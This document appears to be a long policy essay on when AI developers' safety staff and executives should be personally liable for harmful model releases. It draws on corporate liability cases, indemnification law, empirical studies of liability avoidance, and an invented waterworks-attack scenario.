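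Zero Day's *SEC Targets SolarWinds' CISO for Rare Legal Action Over Russian Hack* reported that the SEC had also warned the chief financial officer, Barton Kalsu, that he might face action. But Brown was the only individual the SEC sued. Investors sued separately, alleging that Kevin Thompson, the chief executive at the time, had sold over $20 million of his shares a week before the company disclosed the attack. A Texas judge let their fraud claim against Brown go ahead, partly because Brown had publicly vouched for the company's security. The judge dismissed the fraud claim against Thompson but kept a claim based on his control of the company, according to The D&O Diary's *Dismissal Motion Largely Denied in the SolarWinds Cybersecurity-Related Securities Suit* (2022).

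Stockholders also sued SolarWinds' directors in Delaware under the *Caremark* duty of oversight, alleging that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the two years before the attack. The court called the board's reporting system "subpar" but dismissed the case (Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, 2022, *Chancery Court Addresses Board Responsibility Under Caremark for Cybersecurity Risk*). One reason was that nobody had alleged that the directors knew about certain weaknesses, including the use of "solarwinds123" as a password.

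Brown's written warnings were therefore evidence against him, while the directors' ignorance helped protect them. This gives powerful people a reason to avoid bad news, which defeats the purpose if liability is meant to make them look for it.

### Concealment and poor judgement

These cases support blaming safety staff less than they first appear to, because the authorities accused all three men of deceiving someone. Sullivan's jury convicted him of hiding a breach, not of letting hackers in. Both the judge and the prosecutor complained at his sentencing that other security chiefs had misunderstood this. The prosecutor said the case was not about cybersecurity techniques and was better thought of as obstruction of justice.

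The SEC came closest to punishing a poor safety judgement when, besides alleging fraud, it accused Brown of helping SolarWinds break the rules on internal accounting controls. It argued that those rules covered weak cybersecurity. Judge Engelmayer rejected that argument in 2024 because such controls concern a company's financial transactions. The claims that survived were about misleading investors. The fine on Carlos Abarca over TSB's failed move to a new computer system is a better example of liability for an honest failure.

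Personal liability is easy to justify for a tester who deletes worrying results, and much harder to justify for one who makes an honest mistake. Suppose a tester at an AI developer wrongly concludes that a model would give little help to someone making a biological weapon. If the tester reported the evidence and their doubts honestly, the executives who relied on the report had a fair chance to question it. If the tester deleted the worrying results, the executives did not have that chance.

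It can be difficult to tell concealment from an innocent omission. A tester may leave out an ambiguous result because the summary has to fit on one page, and a prosecutor may later call this concealment. Forkner's message could be read either way. The fairest test is whether the person knew the result was important and kept it from someone entitled to it.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how blame collects around the person nearest a failure. She compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a human with limited control absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

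One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators, though a badly designed control room had made it hard for them to tell what was happening. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, so the pilots suddenly had to take over in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

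Elish writes about people who work with automated systems, so her idea fits the OpenAI staff on call on 27 June very well. They had to rely on monitoring tools that other people had chosen and rules that were unclear about when to stop. If OpenAI had named and dismissed the person who let the evaluation continue, the public might have stopped asking who had left the evaluations without better monitoring.

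The idea also applies to organisations, though it fits some employees who get into trouble better than others. Forkner is a good example. Plane & Pilot's *Boeing Test Pilot Found Not Guilty For His Role in MCAS Fiasco* reports that some people called him "Boeing's fall guy". The idea fits Sullivan less well, because he had real power and used it to mislead a regulator. Kalanick escaped prosecution, but that was a reason to charge him too, not to acquit Sullivan.

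### Whether personal exposure makes staff report less

Many security chiefs have said that these cases frightened them. Orrick received 186 letters before he sentenced Sullivan, including one signed by more than 50 security chiefs. A 2024 survey for BlackFog, a security software company, found that 70% of security leaders thought worse of the job because of stories about personal liability. But an opinion poll for a vendor is weak evidence of whether they would turn it down. In British banking, where liability is broader, most firms told the PRA that liability had not made senior jobs harder to fill.

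Liability may have a more serious effect on what people write down. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared the SEC's suit against Brown would discourage security chiefs from documenting weaknesses. Brown told a conference in 2026 that staying silent after the attack would have been safest for his own liability, though it would probably have put the company out of business. He and another security chief now advise companies to adopt policies on how staff write about security and to monitor staff messages, according to TechTarget's *Watch your words*. This is sensible legal advice, but it could be bad for safety. A tester at an AI developer who would have written "our monitoring is terrible", which is useful information for the chief executive, may write something vaguer after being trained on such a policy.

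There is also evidence of the opposite effect. Sullivan's lawyer told the court that the case had led companies to err on the side of disclosure. The lawyer was arguing for a lighter sentence, so he had a reason to say that the industry had already learned its lesson. But the claim is plausible, because a security chief who might go to prison for hiding a breach has a strong reason to report it.

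Better evidence comes from Danish air traffic control. Until 2001, controllers who reported their own mistakes risked punishment, and they filed at most around 15 reports a year. Denmark then passed a law that made reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from penalties, except in serious cases such as gross negligence. In the first year, controllers filed more than 900. The same law also made it an offence not to report an incident, which probably explains some of the increase.

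### Why safety staff shouldn't have full immunity

The Danish law is also a good argument against exempting safety staff from liability altogether. It protected people who reported their mistakes and penalised those who kept quiet, whereas full immunity would protect both.

Immunity would also weaken safety staff in arguments with their bosses. If an executive asks a tester to leave a bad result out of a report to a regulator, the tester can now reply that this could be a crime. With immunity, the tester would have to rely on conscience alone, and would know that a more obliging colleague faced no legal risk either. Sullivan's prosecutor similarly said that security chiefs should do what the law requires, not what the company wants.

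A duty to speak up is fair only if the company can't punish people for it. The table compares three laws that protect staff at AI developers.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees whose job is to deal with the most serious safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can act on it |
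| EU Whistleblower Directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or a public authority, and the public in limited cases |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US listed companies) | Employees and some contractors | Fraud against stockholders and violations of SEC rules | Managers, federal agencies and Congress |

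SB 53 is the most useful of these to a safety researcher in San Francisco, because it can cover a danger that breaks no law. But the danger must come from a "catastrophic" risk, meaning one that involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 would not have protected an engineer outside the safety team who saw the agents' message board in May. A tester who expects a legal release to lead to ten deaths may fall outside all three laws. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would help by covering a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

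Since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, an employee who reports that the company has misled investors about a model's safety has a federal claim under Sarbanes-Oxley if the company retaliates.

Contracts can discourage staff from speaking out even where the law protects them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after it became public. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company fired him partly for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his dismissal.

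### When a safety officer could fairly be liable

Anyone on the safety staff who deliberately hides a danger from people entitled to know about it should be liable. A safety officer could also fairly be held liable for a careless judgement, but only if the job comes with enough authority, money, access to the board and protection from dismissal.

The officer needs the authority to refuse a release, which Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer appears to have and OpenAI's advisers do not. If the board can overrule the officer, it should have to do so in writing, so that the directors answer for the result.

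The budget has to cover the tests the officer thinks necessary, including the staff and computing power they require. Suppose an officer asks for three weeks of testing and the chief executive allows one. The officer should answer for how well they used that week and for stating clearly what they didn't test. The chief executive should answer for the decision not to allow the other two weeks.

Access to the board means that the safety officer meets the directors regularly without the chief executive and can ask for a meeting at short notice. SolarWinds' directors could say that warnings had never reached them, which would be much harder for directors who hear from the safety officer every month.

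A veto is worth little without protection from dismissal, which is the condition developers are least likely to offer voluntarily. One solution would be to let only the independent directors remove the officer, and to require them to give their reasons to a regulator.

European data protection law already gives a similar post three of these four things. Many organisations must appoint a data protection officer, who advises on the rules and monitors compliance. The organisation must give the officer enough resources, let them report directly to top management, and may not dismiss or penalise them for doing the job. But the officer can't veto the organisation's decisions, and European regulators say the officer is not personally responsible if the organisation breaks the rules. An AI safety officer with a real veto could reasonably carry more liability than that, if taking reasonable steps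 were a full defence.

Sullivan told the judge that he now advises other security chiefs to demand transparency from their companies and to quit if they are ignored. Anyone offered a safety officer's job would do better to ask for these conditions before accepting, while the company still needs their signature and they have not yet approved anything.

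## Whether liability leads companies to spread or hide responsibility

A safety officer who asks for a veto and a budget before taking the job is trying to avoid unfair blame. Senior executives can protect themselves too, and they have more control over how the company is run. If a law makes individuals answer for harmful releases, a chief executive may pay for better tests, as lawmakers intended. But it may be cheaper to reorganize the company so that it is hard to hold anyone senior responsible.

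A company can shield individuals from liability by spreading a decision across so many people that none of them clearly made it, hiding who made it, moving it to another company or place, or paying the costs for whoever is blamed.

### Spreading the decision

Suppose a chief executive wants to launch a model that the head of testing considers unsafe, and refers the decision to a committee of nine. The security team signs the file's security section, the policy team signs the misuse section, and the head of testing signs only to confirm that the test results are accurate. Everyone signs honestly, and the model launches without anyone having signed a statement that it was safe enough to launch.

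Delegation can have a similar effect. If the chief executive passes the decision to a vice-president, who passes it to a product manager, the product manager would probably be too junior to convict in Britain under section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, as the assistant manager was in *R v Boal*. A prosecutor would then have to show that the chief executive was neglectful in letting a product manager decide.

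A fixed rule can remove the decision. The essay *Accountability Sinks* describes a couple who take weekly turns at washing up. When one of them falls ill, the dishes pile up, and the other feels no responsibility because it isn't their week. The title is the writer Dan Davies's term for a formal process that replaces human judgement. An AI developer would create an accountability sink if it automatically released every model that scored below a set level on its danger tests. If the tests missed a danger, the staff could say they had followed the rule. But somebody chose the rule, and an investigator should ask that person why it left no room for judgement.

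Picking out one individual may not solve the problem. The criminologist John Braithwaite and the lawyer Brent Fisse used interviews at Japanese companies to identify four ways companies do this. The head of the company may accept the blame as a matter of honour, the most senior person on the spot may be held responsible, as a ship's captain would be, the company may have nominated someone beforehand, or it may look for whoever was at fault. They concluded that all four can be unjust and ineffective when a decision was more or less collective. If the nine committee members decided jointly, it would be fairer to judge what each of them did.

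### Hiding who decided

A company can also have one clear decision-maker but hide that person's role. For example, the chief executive might approve a launch by phone, while the minutes record only that the committee "noted" the release date. Or a lawyer might join every discussion of bad test results so that the company can later argue that the discussions were confidential legal advice.

Deleting messages automatically has the same effect, whatever the reason for it. In a 2023 lawsuit over Google's app store, Judge James Donato found that Google had let employees decide which chats to keep, although it had a duty to preserve evidence. The rest disappeared after 24 hours. The case concerned competition law, but a court investigating a model release would need the same kind of messages.

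Deliberate ignorance is harder to detect than the destruction of records, because no record was ever made. An executive can ask to see only a summary, or decline to pay for a test that might delay the launch. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The industry formally complied with regulations while serious safety problems persisted. Kierans and colleagues worry that the same could happen when AI developers use their most advanced models internally, where outside regulators can't see them.

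American criminal law partly addresses this through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which lets a court treat a defendant as having known a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. This would cover an executive who told a tester not to put a bad result in writing, but probably not one who never asked.

### Moving the decision elsewhere

Suppose a developer sets up a subsidiary to sell its agents, gives it $50 million and one director, and licenses the model to it. If an agent then does $2 billion of damage to a hospital group, the subsidiary goes bankrupt and the developer argues that it doesn't owe the debt. Lawyers and economists call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it can't pay everything it owes.

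A developer may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes, even if it hasn't tried to avoid liability. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that probably no AI company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. For comparison, he cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Friedman proposes making the other leading developers cover whatever the responsible company couldn't pay, in proportion to how risky each of them is, which would give them a reason to watch one another.

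Moving a release to a subsidiary also changes who appears to have made the decision. The parent's executives can say that the subsidiary's director approved the launch. A developer could also hire a small testing company and treat its report as the approval. If the report is careless, the victims can sue the testing company, but it will have few assets to pay damages.

A developer could also reincorporate in a state such as Nevada, which excuses directors and officers from most damages claims by the company and its stockholders, even if the company's charter doesn't mention this. But the move would do little to protect them from a lawsuit by an injured Californian, because a California court would normally apply California law to an injury there. Launching through a subsidiary also doesn't protect an executive at the parent company who personally ordered the launch, because people remain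 liable for wrongs they take part in.

### Paying the bill

Indemnification is a company's promise to pay the legal costs, settlements or penalties of its directors and officers. It is justified because few sensible people would join a board if they could lose their house to an unfounded lawsuit. Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are incorporated, gives companies a lot of freedom to protect their leaders.

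Under section 145 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a company can cover an officer's legal costs, damages, settlements and fines when an outsider sues or a prosecutor brings charges. The officer must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving the company's interests, or at least not harming them. In a criminal case, the officer must also have had no reasonable cause to think their conduct was unlawful. The company can pay the legal costs during the case, provided the officer promises to repay the money if they turn out not to qualify for coverage.

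This weakens the responsible corporate officer doctrine, because an executive convicted without knowing about the violation will often have acted in good faith, and under section 145 a conviction doesn't by itself prove otherwise. The company could therefore reimburse the executive's fine in many of the cases the doctrine is meant to cover, but it could not relieve an executive of a prison sentence like the three months the DeCosters received.

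Delaware law is stricter when stockholders sue a director on the company's behalf, because otherwise the company would be paying damages to itself. The company can cover only the director's legal costs, and it needs the court's permission to do so if the court finds the director liable.

Insurance covers much of this gap. A Delaware company can buy insurance for its directors and officers even against losses it is not allowed to pay itself, which is how insurers came to pay the Boeing settlement. In *RSUI v. Murdock* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the state's public policy does not forbid insurance against fraud. Policies normally exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but the exclusion often applies only after a final judgment, so an executive who settles first may still be covered. California forbids insurers to cover wilful acts, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters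 there, so their executives' coverage may depend on which state's law governs the policy.

Section 102(b)(7) of the same Delaware law allows charter clauses that excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and since 2022 these clauses can also cover some senior officers. They can't excuse disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of the law. They protect officers only against stockholders' own claims, not claims made on the company's behalf. They can mainly cover officers in listed posts, such as chief executive and head of finance, and the highest-paid executives. A safety officer may be none of these, and so could lack a protection that the chief executive who signed the same approval has.

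For an executive who approved a harmful release, the rules work out roughly as follows.

| What the executive faces | Can the company pay? | Can insurance pay? | Can a charter clause excuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages to an injured person | Yes, if the executive acted in good faith | Usually | No |
| Damages to the company, after stockholders sue on its behalf | No, only legal costs | Usually, unless a court finds deliberate wrongdoing | Only for careless directors |
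| A criminal fine | Yes, if the executive also had no reason to think the conduct unlawful | Usually not | No |
| Prison or a ban from the industry | No | No | No |

If the Raines won damages from Sam Altman for negligence, a charter clause would not protect him, but OpenAI could probably pay the damages for him. The family would still get its money, and Altman might lose little except his reputation.

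### The vice-presidents responsible for going to jail

The best-known example of a company preparing for personal liability comes from *Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1984), for which Braithwaite interviewed 131 drug company executives in the United States, Australia, Mexico, Guatemala and the United Kingdom. According to Lexchin, who writes about corruption in the drug industry, two of the American executives had the job title "vice-president responsible for going to jail". If a court convicted their companies and imposed a prison sentence, they would serve it.

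It suggests that some companies had thought about who would take the punishment and had chosen someone below the chief executive. But we can't tell from two executives out of 131 how common this was. Some companies may have done the same and kept quiet about it, and the title sounds at least partly like a joke. The interviews also can't establish that liability caused the arrangement, because Braithwaite did not compare the companies with similar ones that faced no such threat.

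The arrangement also looks uncomfortably like designating someone to take the blame, since a British bank's responsibilities map settles in advance who will answer for a failure. The difference is whether that person has the power to prevent the failure. A drug company's vice-president is a scapegoat rather than an accountable officer if he can't stop a bad batch of medicine from leaving the factory.

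A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend each other's work, suggests the role once belonged to the chief legal officer and may since have passed to the head of compliance. The review discusses Washington Mutual, an American bank that went through nine chief compliance officers in seven years. The reviewer thinks frequent firing could frighten an officer into keeping problems from the board. But the tenth officer did tell the board, and the reviewer believes this was because the officer felt no loyalty to it. If an AI developer kept replacing its safety officer, outsiders should ask whether the officers were failing or were bringing unwelcome news.

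### Whether liability pushes risky work into small companies

The best statistical evidence on avoiding liability is about companies, not individuals. It can show whether companies reorganise or take less care when the law changes who must pay, but it applies to executives only by analogy.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers that take years to appear, such as chemicals that make workers ill decades later. A large company can hand the dangerous work to a small one, which may have closed or run out of money by the time anyone sues. Ringleb and Wiggins used regression analysis to separate the effects of several factors on how many small companies entered the US economy between 1967 and 1980. They estimated that the incentive to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations by roughly 20%.

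The effect is large, but the method is indirect. Small companies can enter a risky industry for many reasons, so counting new ones doesn't show that large companies handed over their most dangerous work. A later study by the economists Anna Alberini and David Austin, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, compared US states that adopted strict liability for pollution at different times. Strict liability made accidental releases less frequent and less severe. Small companies, which had less to lose, may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown. Together the two studies suggest that liability can push risk towards companies that can't pay for the damage, even while reducing accidents overall.

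### Oil tankers after the *Exxon Valdez*

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 greatly increased liability for spills, and many states allowed unlimited liability. People in the industry predicted that the big oil companies would stop carrying their own oil and leave the shipping to small operators with old ships and few assets.

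Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found the opposite. Using US Army Corps of Engineers shipping records from 1982 to 1996, Brooks tracked the share of domestic crude oil that about 20 of the largest oil companies shipped themselves. That share stayed between 27% and 29% until 1989, jumped to 62.2% in 1990 and settled at around 67%. In Britain, which had no comparable change in the law, the amount that the big companies shipped rose by 12% between 1989 and 1990 and fell back by 1991, while in the United States the amount they carried on tankers rose by 114% and stayed high.

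Brooks explains this with a simple model. A large company has a job worth $100 if it goes well and nothing if there is an accident, which causes $1,000 of damage. Careful work costs $10 and carries a 1% risk of an accident, while careless work costs $2 and carries a 2% risk. If the company does the job itself, it earns an average of $79 by being careful ($99 in expected value, minus $10 for care and $10 in expected damages) and $76 by being careless.

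Now suppose the company can hire a contractor that has only $500. The contractor can't pay more than half the damage, so careless work gives the two of them a total of $86. That is $7 more than the large company made by doing the work carefully, because the victims bear the rest of the loss.

The result changes if a court might make the large company pay what the contractor can't. Suppose there is a 65% chance of this and the large company can't check how careful the contractor is.

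| Who does the work | Average profit if an accident costs $1,000 | Average profit if it costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The large company, carefully | $79 | $69 |
| A careless contractor, when the large company never pays the rest | $86 | $86 |
| A careless contractor, when there is a 65% chance that it does | $79.50 | $66.50 |

Higher damages make hiring a contractor more attractive if the large company can always avoid paying, but they make the company want to do the work itself if it will probably have to pay anyway. Oil companies had good reason to expect to pay, because some states made cargo owners liable as well as ship owners, and a spill could badly hurt a company's reputation.

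The jump in 1990 is surprisingly sudden, however. The act became law only in August of that year, and the big companies' share of the US tanker fleet barely changed until 1993. Brooks puts this down to the cost of buying and selling ships. He checked the shipping records in several ways, but they may still exaggerate how quickly the companies changed. Wood, in *An Investigation of Liability and the Oil Tanker Market*, gives some independent support, finding that the big companies' tankers were more likely than others to call at ports where cargo owners were also liable.

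Some people in the industry did look for ways around the law. Shipowners found that changing a ship's operator let them put off complying with new rules that required proof they could pay for a spill. The coast guard usually received about 124 new applications a month, but in December 1994 it received 615. One entrepreneur offered to buy refiners' oil and own it while it was at sea, for a fee of 10 cents a barrel.

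### Parent companies and pollution

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied what happens when parent companies become harder to sue. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent company is liable as the operator of a bankrupt subsidiary's toxic site only if it directly ran the site. Before that, appeals courts in some parts of the country had held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary, or even if they only had the power to control it. The ruling gave parents new protection in those regions and changed little elsewhere.

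The study covered 6,953 parent companies and compared plants in the two kinds of region before and after the ruling, including plants that belonged to the same parent. Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5–9% more toxic pollution into the ground. They also made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing improvements to their production processes. Akey and Appel found no detectable change in output or employment, so higher production does not explain the extra pollution.

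This is probably the most convincing of the three studies, since the companies did not choose when or where the law would change. But it measured how existing subsidiaries behaved, not whether companies created new ones to escape liability. Another study, described in the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*, comes closer to that question. It found that each extra layer in a corporate group was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. But the layers may not have increased pollution, since companies with dirtier businesses may have more reason to add them.

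### What this suggests about executives

A chief executive who leaves a release decision to a weak subordinate is in some ways like an oil company that hires a cheap tanker. If only the subordinate can be held liable, delegating is an easy way to avoid blame. A chief executive who will probably have to answer for the subordinate's mistakes has more reason to appoint someone competent or to make the decision personally.

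The pollution study suggests that if the law protected everyone except the person who signed the approval, those higher up might spend less on safety, even without reorganising anything. Akey and Appel also found that the increase in pollution came mainly from companies whose executives' pay rose with share-price volatility. Executives with large stock awards at an AI developer may be in a similar position.

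But an executive can't move risky decisions into a separate legal entity, as a company can by quickly creating a subsidiary. Executives can also go to prison, so even a small chance of personal ruin may affect their decisions more than a fine affects a large company's. That could make them both more careful and more eager to avoid responsibility. None of these studies shows which effect would be larger.

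Akey and Appel cite one study of managers' personal liability, in which Peter Koudijs and colleagues examined New England bankers after the American Civil War. New laws on married women's property had put part of some bankers' household wealth beyond the reach of creditors. Banks whose managers had married under these laws took more risks and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. This supports the idea that personal exposure makes managers careful, although nineteenth-century bankers did not have modern legal departments to turn to.

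### Telling avoidance from ordinary organisation

Nothing public appears to show that any AI developer has arranged its release decisions to protect individuals from liability. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and Founder LLC have stated purposes other than avoiding blame, and OpenAI's structure is complicated largely because it began as a charity. Companies also have other reasons to spread responsibility, since committees catch mistakes and a company with dozens of models has to delegate.

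A change that closely followed a new liability and had no other good explanation would be better evidence of avoidance. Suppose a developer's chief executive approved every launch until a law made approvers liable, and a vice-president signed every launch afterwards. If emails showed the chief executive still choosing the dates, the change would look like avoidance. It would also be suspicious if the minutes became shorter only where they dealt with safety, or if a company moved its riskiest product, but not the profits, into a subsidiary with little insurance. An internal memo giving liability as the reason would be stronger evidence, but most lawyers would avoid writing one.

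Researchers would also need a comparison with companies that the law did not affect, like the one Brooks made with Britain. With California's SB 53, they could compare how developers just above and just below its revenue threshold record their decisions. But very few developers are that close to the threshold, and SB 53's penalties fall on the company, so this comparison too would mostly measure how companies respond to their own liability.

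### Closing the gaps

The simplest remedy for spreading responsibility is to make the chief executive answer for every release unless the company has validly assigned that decision to someone else. In the example of the nine-member committee, nobody had accepted responsibility for the decision to launch, so the chief executive would have to answer for it.

The result depends heavily on what the law counts as a valid assignment of responsibility. Italy's workplace safety law, Legislative Decree 81 of 2008, is a good model. It lets an employer delegate many of its safety duties, but only in a dated document, and only to someone who has the necessary experience, powers and spending authority and who accepts in writing. An executive appointed to take the blame would fail this test if they could not stop production or pay for repairs. Some companies would still appoint someone who had these powers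 on paper but was afraid to use them, so the person also needs protection from dismissal.

A chief executive who validly delegates safety duties should still keep some responsibility. Under the Italian law, the employer must still supervise the delegate and can't delegate the overall risk assessment at all. At an AI developer, the chief executive would likewise have to provide resources and follow up on warnings. But if the chief executive answered for everything, the delegate might take less care. Brooks raises the same concern about small contractors who expect victims to sue their wealthy client.

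It is easier to restrict companies from paying their executives' fines, because regulators already do this elsewhere. Britain's FCA forbids financial firms to pay the fines it imposes on their staff or to arrange insurance against them. US law similarly forbids a company to pay an officer's fine for bribing foreign officials. An AI law could adopt the same rule, though a company could get around it by giving the executive a larger bonus the next year. A regulator could ask to see the executive's pay for a few years after the fine, or rely more on bans, since a bonus can't undo a ban.

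The rule should cover only penalties. Executives need help with legal costs, because innocent people also have to defend themselves. Damages should remain insurable, since an executive's savings would rarely be enough to compensate the victims of a serious AI accident.

To stop companies from moving decisions elsewhere, a law has to cover people who control a release from outside the company that formally makes it. British company law already recognizes shadow directors, people whose instructions the directors usually follow. A law using this definition would cover a parent company executive, founder or trustee who told the company when to launch.

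For individuals, the test should be whether they used their power. If having it were enough, Anthropic's trustees might have to answer for a launch that nobody told them about. For parent companies, the broader test of having power, which some courts used before *Bestfoods*, seems better. A parent company can afford to supervise its subsidiary, and the pollution data suggest that it will do less to prevent harm if the law doesn't hold it responsible.

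Hiding responsibility is probably the hardest to prevent. Kierans and colleagues want developers to document how they weigh risks against benefits, and why. This record would be most useful if developers had to complete it before each release and send a copy to a regulator, so that nobody could change it later to make the company look better. It should identify who made the decision and who objected, and list the tests that the company considered but did not run. Requiring an executive to sign that list and explain why the tests were not run would make deliberate ignorance more difficult.

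Lawyers might write the record and leave out anything useful. A law could reduce this risk by stating that an honest doubt in the record does not by itself prove negligence. If there were no record, a court could presume that the chief executive had approved the release and known about the warnings staff had sent to their managers, unless the chief executive could show otherwise. The chief executive would then be worse off with no record than with one full of doubts. In a criminal trial, however, the prosecutor should still have to prove knowledge without relying on this presumption.

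### Making the company find out who was responsible

All these measures require someone outside the company to work out what happened inside it. Fisse and Braithwaite (1993), in *Corporations, Crime and Accountability*, propose making the company do much of that work. They were concerned that prosecutors often didn't charge individuals for corporate crimes, and that existing law didn't guarantee that a punished company would discipline anyone. Granik (2026), in *The Search for Accountability in Corporate Criminal Law*, argues that accountability remains elusive because the United States in effect has one system of criminal law for street crime and another for corporate crime.

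Under Fisse and Braithwaite's proposal, a court that found a company responsible could order it to investigate itself, identify those responsible, discipline them and report back. If the company did this badly, the court would impose harsher penalties. In *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment* (2022), Braithwaite extends the principle to everyone who should answer for the offence, including directors, individual departments and outside firms such as auditors. Most of them would face something milder than a criminal sentence.

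In the case of the Hugging Face breach, such an order would require OpenAI to explain who decided to run the evaluations without its monitoring tools, who let them continue on 27 June, and what it had done about each person. OpenAI could find the answers far more easily than a prosecutor, because it already has the messages and can question its staff. It could also match the consequences to each person's part, for example by retraining one and dismissing another. The proposal is therefore well suited to decisions that a company has spread across many people.

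Parts of the idea are already in use. Braithwaite notes that companies that settle with prosecutors sometimes agree to fire, reassign or discipline executives. He also argues that boards need the threat of punishment for the company, because without it directors may feel too beholden to a powerful chief executive to act. One corporate leader he and Fisse interviewed called such directors "pet rocks".

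But the court could make an order only after finding the company liable, and it is not clear that OpenAI committed any offence. There is also little evidence that punishing companies deters crime, as Braithwaite himself acknowledges. He thinks there is much stronger evidence for detecting more offences and responding to them in several ways, including punishment.

The most serious objection is that the company would choose who takes the blame. Uber cooperated with the prosecution of Joe Sullivan, while its former chief executive faced no charges. A developer under a court order might discipline three engineers and report that it had dealt with the matter. The court should therefore appoint an independent investigator and give the accused staff a chance to answer. If staff are disciplined but the managers above them are not, the investigator should have to explain why in writing.

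## Which individual should answer: the candidates compared on one case

Anyone judging a company's account of who was to blame needs a way to compare the people involved. The release below is invented, but it combines problems that real developers have had or could easily have.

### An invented release

Suppose a developer has built a new model that works as an agent. Two testers check whether it can attack industrial control systems, the computers that run facilities such as power stations and waterworks. In 3 of 20 attempts, it takes over a simulated waterworks. The testers can't tell whether the model is that capable or whether a flaw in the simulation made the task too easy. They write a 40-page report and ask for six more weeks to find out.

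Their research lead has to cut the report to one page. The lead distrusts the simulation and writes that the team found no consistent evidence that the model can attack such systems. The safety officer, who has no veto, reads the page, talks to one of the testers, and sends the chief executive a short memo advising a six-week delay. The chief executive reads the page and the memo, doesn't ask for the full report, and approves the launch because a rival is about to release a similar model.

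Two days before the launch, the board's safety committee receives a two-page briefing that mentions some follow-up testing. None of the directors asks what the testing is for. The company's trustees, who elect most of its directors, hear about the launch a day after it happens. Three months later, criminals use the model to attack a town's waterworks. Around 300 people fall ill and four die.

### Five criteria

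We can judge each person by five criteria:

- Authority: whether their yes or no decides the release.
- Knowledge: what they knew, and what they would have learned by asking the questions their job required.
- Ability to stop the release: whether they could have prevented it in practice, in the time they had.
- Gain: what they stood to win from going ahead, such as money or prestige.
- Independence: whether they could object without risking their job or the favour of someone who wanted the launch.

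People with authority, knowledge and the ability to stop a release have very little excuse for letting a dangerous one go ahead. If someone stands to gain, that is a good reason to ask them to explain their judgement, though it is not a fault in itself. A lack of independence partly excuses keeping quiet, but not hiding a result.

In *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026), Rosenbacke and colleagues draw a similar list from theories of governance. They write that people control AI only if they have authority, information, independence and accountability, and enough time to use them. They admit that none of these theories shows that their proposals would work. Three of the researchers also build tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies reviewing more decisions.

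| Person | Authority | Knowledge | Ability to stop it | Gain | Independence | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | None | High, but unsure | Low | Small | Low | An honest report |
| Research lead | None | High | Some, by passing on the doubt | Moderate | Low | The softened summary |
| Safety officer | Advice only | Moderate | Low | Small | Depends on who can dismiss them | The quality of the advice |
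| Chief executive | Full | Moderate, and could easily have learned more | High | Large | Low, because of their own stake | The release |
| Board committee | Can order a delay | Low, but could have asked | Some, with two days left | Some, if they own shares | Fairly high | Failing to ask |
| Trustees | Only over who the directors are | None before the launch | None | None | High | Their choice of directors |

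The testers did their job. They could have gone over the research lead's head, but they had no strong reason to, since the safety officer had already spoken to one of them.

The research lead's wording could have affected whether a delay seemed worthwhile. Suppose a six-week delay would have cost $40 million and prevented the attack, which did $1 billion of harm. Judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that it is careless to skip a precaution if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability, according to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*. By that rule, the delay was worthwhile if the chance of such an attack was above 4%. The testers might have put the chance at 10%, which makes the expected harm $100 million. Someone who read only the research lead's page might have put it at 1%, which makes the expected harm $10 million, and launched believing the delay wasn't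 worth its cost.

But the chief executive had also read the safety officer's memo, which was a good reason to doubt the 1%. Reading the full report would have taken an hour or two. Rosenbacke and colleagues think a review should judge the decision, not its outcome. They would check whether the company had disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and left the critic alone. The chief executive approved the launch without answering the memo, so the decision would have been bad even if nobody had attacked the waterworks.

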